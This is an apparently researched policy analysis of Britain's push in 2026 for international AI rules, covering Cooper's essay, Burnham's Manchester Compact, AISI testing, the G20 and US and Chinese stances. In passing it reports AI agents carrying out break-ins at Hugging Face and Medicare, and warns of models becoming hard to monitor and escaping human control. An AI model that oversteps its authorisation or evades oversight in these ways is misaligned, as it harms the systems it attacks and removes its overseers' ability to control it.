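Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing by outsiders in June 2026 and for slower development in September. Companies including Anthropic already let government institutes test their models voluntarily, so a mandate would matter most for developers that refuse. It would also stop the others from dropping out when testing became inconvenient. His call for slower development goes well beyond anything Cooper is quoted as saying. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could fairly ask why Anthropic doesn't slow down on its own. The usual answer is that its competitors would carry on, which is a reason to want a rule that binds them all, though that answer also suits a company that wants to keep selling.

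### Three objections to global rules

Amodei's position raises the suspicion that big companies like regulation because it protects them. People who write the rules for their own industry tend to write rules they can already meet, and AI executives are close to the rule-makers. In June, France invited the heads of leading AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders. In July, a new UN-backed commission held its first meeting. Its roughly 44 members include heads of government and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

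The best protection is to apply the costly duties only above a high threshold, as the EU does, and to have independent people do the testing. Participants in the Brookings discussion generally agreed that AI needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. Voluntary arrangements don't solve the problem either, because American officials have testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which give the largest companies a relationship with the government that a newcomer lacks. A high threshold becomes harder to defend, however, as smaller models become dangerous.

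Others fear governments more than companies. A licensing office can refuse a licence to a critic, and the authorities can call whatever they dislike "unsafe". China's rules already require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If China helps to write a global standard for safe AI, its negotiators may want it to include political requirements. Democratic governments may also be poorly suited to enforcing limits on AI. A memorandum Trump signed on 5 June 2026, for example, orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

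This is a strong argument for keeping the rules narrow. An agreement about stolen models, biological weapons and loss of control would be much harder to use for censorship than one about "harmful content". Inspectors who count chips don't need to read anyone's conversations. Courts and a free press also protect people, but only in countries that have them. The Council of Europe's convention exists to protect rights, but it exempts national security, where abuse may be hardest to see.

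The third objection is that democracies would keep the rules and dictatorships would cheat. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to maintain their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he's right, a rule that slowed American companies would weaken that defence. The reply depends on the rule. Reporting a serious incident would barely slow a leading laboratory, and a few weeks of testing would delay it by a few weeks. Bessent himself said that competition had no bearing on the promise to keep humans involved in major military operations. A lead also doesn't help much if the danger is a model that its own developer can't control, because the leader would reach that danger first.

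The objection is strongest against limits on the pace of development. Undetected cheating would do the most harm under such limits, so governments could not safely accept one until they could find a hidden training run.

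## How the warning fits UK foreign and security policy

Cooper asked for AI rules in an essay mostly about how Britain should manage with less help from the United States. The Next Web noted that shared AI rules are hardest to agree on when America is withdrawing from its old role, which is the situation Cooper described.

### The case for relying less on America

Cooper treated instability, economic coercion, technological change and climate damage as one growing threat because each can make the others worse. British drivers paid more for petrol after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during a war Britain had declined to join, and households paid more for energy after Russia invaded Ukraine. She wrote that countries everywhere feel powerless against such events, and that the frustration is "straining the fabric of democracies". Frustrated voters are presumably easier targets for disinformation,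 which is one way AI could add to the other dangers.

AI also belongs in the essay because no country can protect itself from it alone. Britain could ban every dangerous model at home and still be attacked by somebody using one abroad. Climate change poses a similar problem, since Britain produces only about 1% of global emissions, according to *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins, 2026). But almost every country emits carbon, so a coalition without the superpowers can still cut a lot of it, whereas it could do very little about a company training a model in California or Hangzhou.

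Cooper nevertheless wanted Britain to depend less on the United States, one of the two countries that matter most for AI. "We should no longer expect the US to play the role it once did," she wrote, in a passage quoted by GMX, and she expected this to hold whoever was president. Her emphasis had shifted since April, when her *Foreign Secretary Mansion House address to City of London 2026* called the American alliance "indispensable". The two statements don't conflict, because a country can try to depend less on an ally it still needs. Britain had also angered the Trump administration in February by refusing to support the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

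Cooper proposed replacing that dependence with a "more European NATO", in which European members would take over more of the defence work America does now. She also wanted a "closer but stable partnership" with the European Union to replace "endless incremental bargaining".

The EU may not offer one. Maddox and colleagues, of Chatham House, observe that Britain cares more about its trade with the EU than EU countries do. They advise it to finish three half-agreed deals, on food, carbon permits and exchanges for young people, before asking for anything more ambitious. They think this incremental bargaining is what European governments have the patience for. Talks on British access to a €150 billion EU defence fund collapsed in late 2025 over the entry fee and French demands for quotas of national content. Britain has also promised NATO that it will spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035,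 without explaining where the money will come from.

More distance from Washington could help Britain with AI diplomacy, because China has little reason to trust a mediator that always sides with America. But it could also hurt, because much of Britain's influence on AI comes from American companies letting AISI test their models, and neither NATO nor the EU can replace that access.

### From technological edge to guardrails

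Before Cooper's essay, Labour ministers had talked about AI mainly as a source of national strength.

Labour's renaming of AISI was an early sign of its focus on security. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Labour replaced "Safety" with "Security" and directed the institute towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving out bias and free speech. The new name suited the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety and renamed its own institute that June. Critics in Britain thought the change sent the wrong message. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), a briefing by a Conservative peer who wants AI legislation, lists the renaming among the things that damage public trust.

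AISI's work changed less than its name. It still studies loss of control, and its research on how hard AI systems are becoming to monitor would also have fitted the old name.

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which outside experts wrote for the government, recommended a rapid shift towards AI and autonomous systems in the armed forces. Ministers promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. The National Security Strategy, published later that month, made stronger "sovereign" capabilities one of its main aims. A summary by the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, lists keeping up with science and technology among the strategy's challenges, alongside illegal migration and cyber risks. In both documents, national advantage was a much higher priority than international rules on AI.

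David Lammy, Cooper's predecessor, gave AI a much larger place in foreign policy the following month. In *Foreign Secretary Speech*, delivered in Singapore, he predicted a "paradigm shift in the distribution and exercise of power" and complained that foreign ministers hardly discussed it. He wanted diplomats to use AI themselves, for instance to spot crises early or to test Britain's policies against hypothetical attacks before an adversary made real ones.

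Lammy also put advantage first. He said Britain's influence would inevitably decline without a "technological edge". He called for common standards, but only with partners inside "a perimeter of values", naming Singapore, the EU, India and above all the United States. Such standards might help friendly countries work together, but they wouldn't restrain China, and he didn't suggest they would.

Cooper's Mansion House speech on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, did not mention AI by name. She spoke briefly of "rapid technological change" that created opportunities and vulnerabilities. The speech put rules for shipping first. Cooper argued that Britain had helped to build an international consensus on freedom of the seas more than a century ago and would champion it again over Hormuz. Three months later she made almost the same argument about AI, citing nuclear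 safety as the consensus Britain had helped to build.

Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, returned to the theme of national strength in a speech at RUSI on 28 April. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. She wanted Britain to gain leverage by becoming a supplier that others couldn't do without. She planned to back British AI companies, starting with a £500 million fund, and then to work with other middle powers on investment, security and standards.

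That fund is roughly a thousandth of what the biggest cloud companies were expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026, so Britain can't match their spending. Kendall's aim of owning a few essential parts, such as specialised chips, is more realistic. She calculated that 5% of the future market for AI chips would bring in $50 billion, though she didn't say how Britain would win that share.

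Cooper's essay broke with this line by putting agreement ahead of advantage, at least in the passage on AI, and by calling for rivals to be included in the talks. She isn't quoted as explaining what had changed since April. The most likely reasons seem to be AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and the Five Eyes warning about cyberattacks, which both came between April and her essay.

### Growth against restraint

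If Kendall is right that AI decides which countries are rich and well armed, a country that limits it gives up some wealth or military strength. Her speech describes the thinking that makes rules hard to agree, in which governments that glimpse a powerful technology rush to build it before their rivals do. A British minister who talks this way at home will find it awkward to tell Washington or Beijing to slow down.

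Britain's pursuit of growth also draws it towards American companies, which have the money, the chips and the best models. The centrepiece of Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025 was a Technology Prosperity Deal meant to bring investment in British technology and AI. Kendall said in April 2026 that the government remained committed to it. By August the deal was "essentially frozen", according to Maddox and colleagues, because the US government objected to Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

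Those rules are far milder than limits on frontier AI would be, so the dispute gives some idea of what Britain might lose by imposing such limits. But it also weakens the argument for holding back, because the deal stalled even though Britain had passed no frontier AI law. Maddox and colleagues conclude that complying with American demands gives Britain little protection and that Burnham shouldn't drop policies he wants just to appease Trump.

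The same problem exists in defence. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, published in the same magazine as Cooper's essay, Tinline (2026) warns that America offers the most advanced military technology at the expense of sovereignty. He thinks Britain can develop its own technology without giving up the alliance.

Ministers deny that they have to choose between growth and safety. Kendall argued that people everywhere need confidence in AI tools before they will use them, so safety work makes growth last. The best example is AISI. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, report that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. That access let Britain look for weaknesses in important systems before attackers could. They add that an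 industry that checks and certifies AI has grown up around the institute and employs more than 12,500 people. In their view, industrial strength and diplomatic leverage are "mutually reinforcing".

This argument is persuasive about testing but less so about restraint. Cavanaugh and Singer compare AISI's work to crash-testing a car, but a car that fails a compulsory crash test can't go on sale. AISI has no legal power to keep a model off the market, or even to insist on seeing it. If it upset the companies by publishing harsh results, they could stop cooperating, and Britain would lose the access that makes its advice valuable. There is no sign that AISI has softened its findings for this reason, but it shouldn't have to depend on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

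Critics also doubt that the government knows which limits it wants. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, a report for openDemocracy, Breese (2026) found that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Kendall did rule out pausing AI. She told her RUSI audience that a pause would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other countries would exploit the technology while Britain stood aside. That is a good objection to Britain pausing alone, but it doesn't apply to a limit that every leading country accepts, so Kendall's position leaves room for what Cooper proposed in July.

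### The AI bill that never came

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, ministers proposed binding measures in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, but listed no AI bill. Newspapers had expected one, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

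The bill was then repeatedly delayed. According to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025), Trump's return to office made ministers wary of rules that might soon diverge from American priorities. Labour sources suggested the bill might appear in the next King's Speech, possibly in May 2026. The 2026 speech did not include it, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

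Ministers had by then adopted a cautious position. In February, one told the House of Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation, and would work with other countries to prevent a patchwork of different rules. In the same exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones reminded the government of its praise for the Council of Europe's AI convention. "Fine words," he said of the treaty, which would put binding duties on Britain and which Britain had signed but not ratified.

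Ten days after Cooper's essay appeared, a peer asked the government about AI legislation. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that a "regulation for growth Bill" was on its way and that AISI was supporting international safeguards. A bill with that name could contain useful measures, but it is clearly not the one in the manifesto.

Pressure grew in September. At an event in Parliament on the 7th, researchers and politicians called for licensing of advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Backbench bills rarely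 become law. The government told Figueiredo (2026) that a ban wasn't the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill the same month.

The Foreign Office gave the official position on 28 September, when the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith asked which governments Britain was talking to about regulating superintelligence. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's work with its foreign counterparts and an international network on AI testing that Britain chairs, but mentioned no negotiations. The Foreign Office said existing regulators would deal with most AI systems in Britain "at the point of use".

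Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a medical chatbot or a program that approves loans, because a health or financial regulator already understands what can go wrong. It is poorly suited to the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, because OpenAI was using those agents internally and no hospital or bank had bought them. It's unclear which British regulator would have been responsible if the agents had belonged to a London company.

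In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified this gap and nine others. It said the UK lacks controls on what companies do with models before release, a legal right for officials to examine models, a duty to report incidents, and a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee used the government's own argument that AI will spread through the economy only if people trust it, and said recent break-ins by AI agents have damaged that trust.

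AISI, which ministers had steered towards crime and cyberattacks, meanwhile helped to put loss of control on the prime minister's agenda. It wrote to Burnham on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually improve itself without people. Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

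In remarks published as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always control AI and said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. He did not respond with a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated international principles, which he hopes to secure in a "Manchester Compact", should come before a British AI law.

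### Asking others for rules Britain doesn't have

A foreign minister hearing Britain's request could reasonably ask why Britain hasn't started with the companies on its own soil, especially Google DeepMind. Maddox and colleagues argue similarly that Britain's plan to cut its own emissions strengthens its case when it asks other countries to act on climate change, but its indecision about drilling for gas undermines that case.

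Ministers can fairly reply that they are asking countries to accept limits together, and a government can sincerely offer to sign rules that it wouldn't adopt alone. Harold Macmillan pressed for a nuclear test ban while Britain still had a testing programme. This wasn't hypocritical, because he wanted Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to stop at the same time. Like Britain, the United States has no compulsory testing of frontier models, so Britain isn't asking it to catch up. A tough British law might also make diplomacy harder if Trump took it as another attack on American companies.

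But Macmillan had a nuclear testing programme to give up. Britain has less to trade on AI, so it has to persuade others mainly with expertise and example, and a working law would provide both. If British companies had been reporting serious AI incidents for a year, British officials could tell other governments which definition of an incident worked, how many reports arrived and what they cost. AISI can already share that kind of experience from testing AI models. Australia may soon have more to offer on incident reports, because it plans to penalise slow reporting.

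Waiting for agreement abroad also lets other governments decide when Britain protects itself. If Washington and Beijing refuse to sign, "international principles first" could mean no rules at home either. Burnham could avoid this by setting a date after which Britain will legislate even without an agreement. Parliament could also pass the least controversial rules now, such as those on incident reporting and a legal right for AISI to examine models, and amend them later to fit an international agreement.

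Britain can host talks or propose principles without a law of its own. The lack of one will become a much bigger handicap if Britain asks other countries to make testing compulsory, because they can then ask how compulsory testing works in Britain.

### What analysts expected of Burnham

Two days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Bloomfield (2026) wrote in *Andy Burnham must not bow to Trump* that Burnham had said almost nothing about foreign policy in 25 years in politics, and that diplomats who asked around about his views came away disappointed. Bloomfield wondered whether Burnham would continue Starmer's policy of moving gradually closer to Europe while trying not to offend America.

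Much of the advice Burnham received agreed with Cooper about the direction of policy. *NATO alone will not cut it as US reliability weakens*, a statement from the left-leaning British think tank IPPR, went further than she had and urged him to help lead a new European defence alliance. Maddox and colleagues wanted to keep NATO at the centre. They recommended that he keep relations with Trump "cordial" but be ready to differ from him, notably on digital regulation. They also told Burnham to stop trying to do everything, and named AI governance as one of the few causes that should shape Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

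Cavanaugh and Singer worried more about Burnham's attention to problems at home. He had promised to move money and power out of London. Some data centres faced a 15-year wait for a grid connection, and industrial power cost three times as much as in America. Cavanaugh and Singer thought his choices in the first few months would largely determine whether Britain had any say over AI.

Burnham took up the subject faster than his record suggested. In September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. His wording was very close to Cooper's. Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

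Chatham House's analysts suggested two routes for Britain in late 2026. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) encouraged it to bring together countries other than the superpowers, as these countries increasingly saw the need to cooperate. This would suit Cooper's hope of depending less on any single ally, and Britain could start without anyone's permission. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needed the support of the United States and China.

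## Whether Britain can bring the United States and China to agree

Cooper's plan works only if the rivals Britain brings together agree on rules. A host can help by drafting the first text, choosing whom to invite, and letting each government make concessions to the host that it wouldn't make to its rival. But a host can't make an agreement attractive to a government that expects to do better without one. Macmillan pressed for a nuclear test ban for years before the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one and agreed to it.

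### What happened at Bletchley Park

Cooper's evidence is the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, attended, as did the president of the European Commission, the Italian prime minister and the heads of the main AI companies. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough". He ran the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had helped Britain with parts of the summit, so he was not a neutral judge.

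Sunak invited China to the summit despite the objection of Liz Truss, his predecessor, who wrote to him that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed there. According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days, but Britain left them out of a public meeting on security risks. At the summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for AI to be available to everyone on open-source terms.

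The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union (Singer, 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*). Counts of the signatories vary between 28 and 29 depending on whether they include the EU.

They declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and mentioned both misuse and problems of control. They said developers had a particular responsibility for testing, and promised to work together to identify the risks. The declaration set no limits and was not binding. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had predicted a few days earlier that the summit would produce no regulatory framework, but said it could be an important first step.

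The summit also produced a more practical agreement, under which governments would help to test new models before companies released them. The British chair's statement on testing lists only ten countries and the EU, and China is not among them. Cuéllar writes that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia signed up too, but he seems to have confused this agreement with the declaration. China therefore joined the general declaration, while the United States and its partners made the practical arrangements without it. Bletchley is good evidence that Britain could convene both powers in 2023, but weak evidence that it could get them to accept the same obligations.

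### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Britain hosted the second summit jointly with South Korea in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on the risk they would accept from a model, and not to develop or release one if they couldn't stay within those limits. This was an achievement, although each company would set its own limits. Governments achieved less. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on severe risks, but China, which had signed the first summit's declaration six months earlier, took part without signing.

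When France and India chaired a summit in Paris in February 2025, they dropped "Safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* said the meeting signalled a commitment to accelerating AI and that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement. The United States declined, and so did Britain, which had brought Washington and Beijing together fifteen months earlier. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security, so they can claim to have wanted something stronger. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Donald Trump.

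The Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on the benefits of AI even more than the Paris summit had. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed its closing declaration, which contained no binding commitments. Britain's priorities are clear from the title of the technology department's announcement, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (DSIT, 2026), which covered jobs, public services and projects such as making AI accessible in 40 African languages. These are worthwhile aims, but Britain wasn't using the summit to press for guardrails, though less than five months later Cooper cited Bletchley as proof that it could.

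The institutions Britain started had a longer-lasting influence than the declarations. Singer points out that other countries modelled similar institutes on AISI, and that the UN's plan for a scientific panel on AI built on a report Britain had paid for. Other governments copied these because they were useful, and Britain didn't need the United States and China to sign anything.

### What Washington will accept

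Cooper was asking a lot of the Trump administration. Trump's June order on reviewing models had already ruled out compulsory licensing. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt at a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Instead of new international rules, he wanted the Justice Department to monitor AI under existing law, according to 정's Korean report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026).

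American companies were asking for more AI oversight than President Trump would accept. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for it.

Still, the Trump administration doesn't oppose all controls on AI. In 2026 it ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models and later lifted them. It has also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, held a first round of talks, and promised to keep humans involved in military decisions. It seems to object to others restricting American AI. Washington might therefore accept a text that asks governments to report incidents or compare test methods, especially if it isn't called regulation, but it would not accept a world authority.

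The talks with China are also awkward for Cooper because Washington and Beijing arranged them directly, at meetings between their own leaders, and public accounts mention no British role. The two powers evidently don't need a host if they want an agreement. Britain would have to offer something they can't easily provide themselves, such as a text that other countries will also accept or tests that neither side suspects the other of rigging.

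### What Beijing says it wants

China's official language is much closer to Cooper's. Singer reported in 2024 that Premier Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had both called for measures to keep AI under human control. In its long-term economic plan that summer, the Communist Party called for a body to oversee AI safety and linked the subject to national security. Xi Jinping helped edit a study guide that repeated the point. Chinese leaders also regularly praised Bletchley.

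China would prefer to write the rules in institutions it has helped to design. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and that September he told the UN that China wanted new institutions for global AI governance (Edwards, 2025, *Li Qiang at the U.N*). Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn of a "fragmentation risk", in which separate rules led by the G7 and China split technical standards. Cooper would then lack a single set of rules that both the United States and China accept. Chan and Alden also warn of "hollowness", the risk that new bodies will do little.

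Even if China's statements about control are sincere, they may not lead to the rules Cooper wanted. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which attract users around the world. A rule against releasing dangerous model weights would take away one of China's main advantages over American companies that don't release theirs. Wu's speech at Bletchley suggests that Beijing would resist such a rule.

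Cooper discussed AI in Shenzhen in June 2026, a few weeks before her essay. Liu, the robotics researcher who took part, wrote that the conversation reminded him that AI was "no longer only a technological race", and described it as a test of whether large economies could build the institutions and standards it needs. He flattered his visitors a little by citing Isaac Newton, Adam Smith and Alan Turing as reasons for Britain to be confident, and suggested that British strengths in law and governance would go well with Chinese manufacturing.

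Liu's article is friendly, but it doesn't report what Cooper said or whether anyone proposed a rule. He works for a research institute and can't commit his government to anything.

Singer advised David Lammy, Cooper's predecessor, to discuss emergency plans, shared conditions for stopping work on dangerous models, and research on how to verify safety tests with China. He thought such proposals could help without strengthening China's own AI, but warned that technical exchanges needed care. Britain could make all of these proposals without waiting for a global agreement.

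### Expecting less of Washington while needing it

The main objection to Cooper's plan is that it can't work without the United States, which her own essay told readers not to expect to play its old role, whoever was president. In that role, the United States did much of the work on agreements like these, as with the Baruch Plan and the test ban. Cooper wanted Britain to take over some of this work, though it had far less than the United States to offer or threaten other countries with.

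The most capable AI models are American, and Britain will find it harder to get the United States to sign an agreement if the United States owes it less. In a Chatham House interview, *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on Google DeepMind, says Europe will have to follow America's lead on regulation. If he is right, Cooper's "more European" foreign policy would leave Britain no better placed on AI.

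Cooper's defenders could answthat Britain needs Washington only to refrain from blocking international rules, not to lead on them. That is much easier to get for principles and technical standards, which other countries can adopt first. But Washington's restraint doesn't help with any rule that American companies have to obey.

#### Starting with the middle powers

Britain could begin by working with countries other than the two superpowers. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners on AI security. She added that this shouldn't weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Hague (2026), a former Conservative Foreign Secretary, recommends that middle powers agree on shared norms for new threats and form networks of willing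 countries. He quotes Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, on building coalitions issue by issue.

These countries would have some leverage if they acted together. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes much of the world's fast memory, and the EU has a market that few companies want to leave. If they agreed on one format for incident reports and one set of tests, American companies might find it easier to comply everywhere than to argue with each government, even if the US government signed nothing.

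Chatham House encouraged Britain to take this route in October, but cooperation can take several forms. At the UN in September, Emmanuel Macron proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that no country would have to be a vassal of the great powers. His plan might make France and its partners more independent, but it would also give Cooper's "malign actors" another capable model to download.

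Chatham House (2026) warned in March, in its paper on AI crises, that the middle powers were struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some real choice. Several have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs, so some of their cooperation on AI already happens on Washington's terms.

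#### Using AISI's expertise

AISI's staff know how to test the best models, an expertise that most hosts lack and other governments want to learn. In September, Burnham cited this expertise and Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China when he said Britain was "uniquely positioned" to act as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

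The institute can test some Chinese models without the developers' permission because their weights are public. It could run the same test on American and Chinese models and publish the results. Technical standards also suit Britain, which has good scientists but modest power, because other countries can adopt a well-designed test without a treaty.

A mediator needs both sides' trust, though, and Beijing may not trust Britain. American companies give AISI early access as a favour. In his speech to the UN on 22 September, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. He gave no further detail, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). The partnership may be sensible, but a Chinese diplomat will surely ask how Britain can be both America's partner in AI defence and a neutral judge of AI safety.

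Trade might give Britain a little more leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in July that Britain's promising chip firms, such as Fractile and Olix, could give the government something to offer Washington. These firms are not yet indispensable.

#### Chairing the G20

Britain takes over the chair of the G20 in December 2026. The group includes both the United States and China, and its chair largely sets the agenda. Its members can agree on technology, at least in general terms. Ministers meeting in North Carolina under the American presidency issued a statement on innovation in September, which the British government published (G20 2026).

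The G20 works by consensus and has no way to enforce its agreements. Members can also stay away, as the United States did from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the others adopted a declaration without it. Trump will still be president when Britain hosts, so the others could easily end up adopting an AI text without the United States too.

Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009 and got it to strengthen financial regulation, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Brown is an odd model for anyone who agrees with Cooper, because his summit succeeded during the worst financial crisis in decades, when every government present was frightened and losing money. Burnham wants a similar agreement on AI before a disaster happens.

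In December Krasodomski still favoured using the G20, provided that the United States and China supported the effort. The difficulty is getting that support. Middle powers could start work without it, but a G20 agreement would need it. Britain could combine the two approaches by writing and testing standards with willing countries, then bringing them to the G20. The United States and China might resent standards written in their absence, but would find them harder to dismiss if a dozen countries were already using them.

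### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of senior MPs, that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Ministers had sounded much less ambitious in June, two weeks before Cooper's essay. Lord Patel asked whether international AI rules should classify uses by risk, as rules for atomic energy do. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the best approach was to keep working through multilateral forums and with bilateral partners, according to UK Parliament's record.

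The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for the Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

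The second is the easiest to turn into a rule, because governments could define an incident and set a deadline. It is also close to the channel that Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up. The third could mean a legal right to inspect a model or only a request to see it. So far, Burnham is offering AISI's services to companies rather than imposing them. The fourth is mostly a hope. It includes keeping AI from people who would misuse it but doesn't say how.

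The first guardrail is more demanding than it looks. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, AISI said there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). It added that nobody had reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. If companies must meet the guardrail before they build such systems, then on AISI's account nobody can, and the Compact would amount to a pause. If the guardrail is only an aim, every government can sign up to it and carry on as before. Most of the negotiation will probably be about readings between these two, which differ on how much human oversight is enough.

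Burnham saw the matter as urgent because AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. He said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The weekend before, he had asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research.

The AI Cabinet committee that he will chair can settle arguments between departments, but it can't persuade Beijing. There seem to be some such arguments, since Enikos mentions disagreements inside the government. It also reports that Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and that more technically minded colleagues were scornful in WhatsApp messages when he marvelled at how much the issue had grown in four months.

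#### The timetable

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Enikos reports that Britain's first task will be to win agreement on such technical standards for advanced AI. The Manchester summit follows in November 2027.

A year is quick for diplomacy. The IAEA was founded more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. But if the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it will grow about fivefold between Burnham's announcement and the summit. Standards that name particular tests could be out of date by the time leaders approve them, so the Compact will need a way for experts to update them without another summit.

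#### First responses

Early reactions were mostly about whether Burnham could deliver. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought Burnham's first four months in office suggested his timeline "could shift dramatically". Enikos describes American reservations, China's own ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles, and says Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common standards. Such a coalition would be much easier to form than one that includes China, but it would be much less useful against the danger he described.

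Neither the United States nor China appears to have endorsed the Compact in its first few days. It is too early to conclude much from that, but Trump's speech in September suggests he would reject anything resembling global regulation if Burnham proposed it.

### How the Compact compares with Cooper's request

| | Cooper, July 2026 | Manchester Compact, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Misuse by hostile states, criminals, extremists and terrorists | Loss of control, with misuse in the fourth guardrail |
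| What to agree | Safety principles and standards | Four guardrails, with technical standards to follow |
| Who should agree | The United States, China and other leading AI countries | G20 members |
| Where | Talks that Britain convenes | The G20 |
| When | Before an AI equivalent of Hiroshima | The Manchester summit of November 2027 |
| Legal force | Unstated | Unstated |
| Checks on developers | Unstated | Review by independent experts |
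| Checks on governments | Unstated | Unstated |

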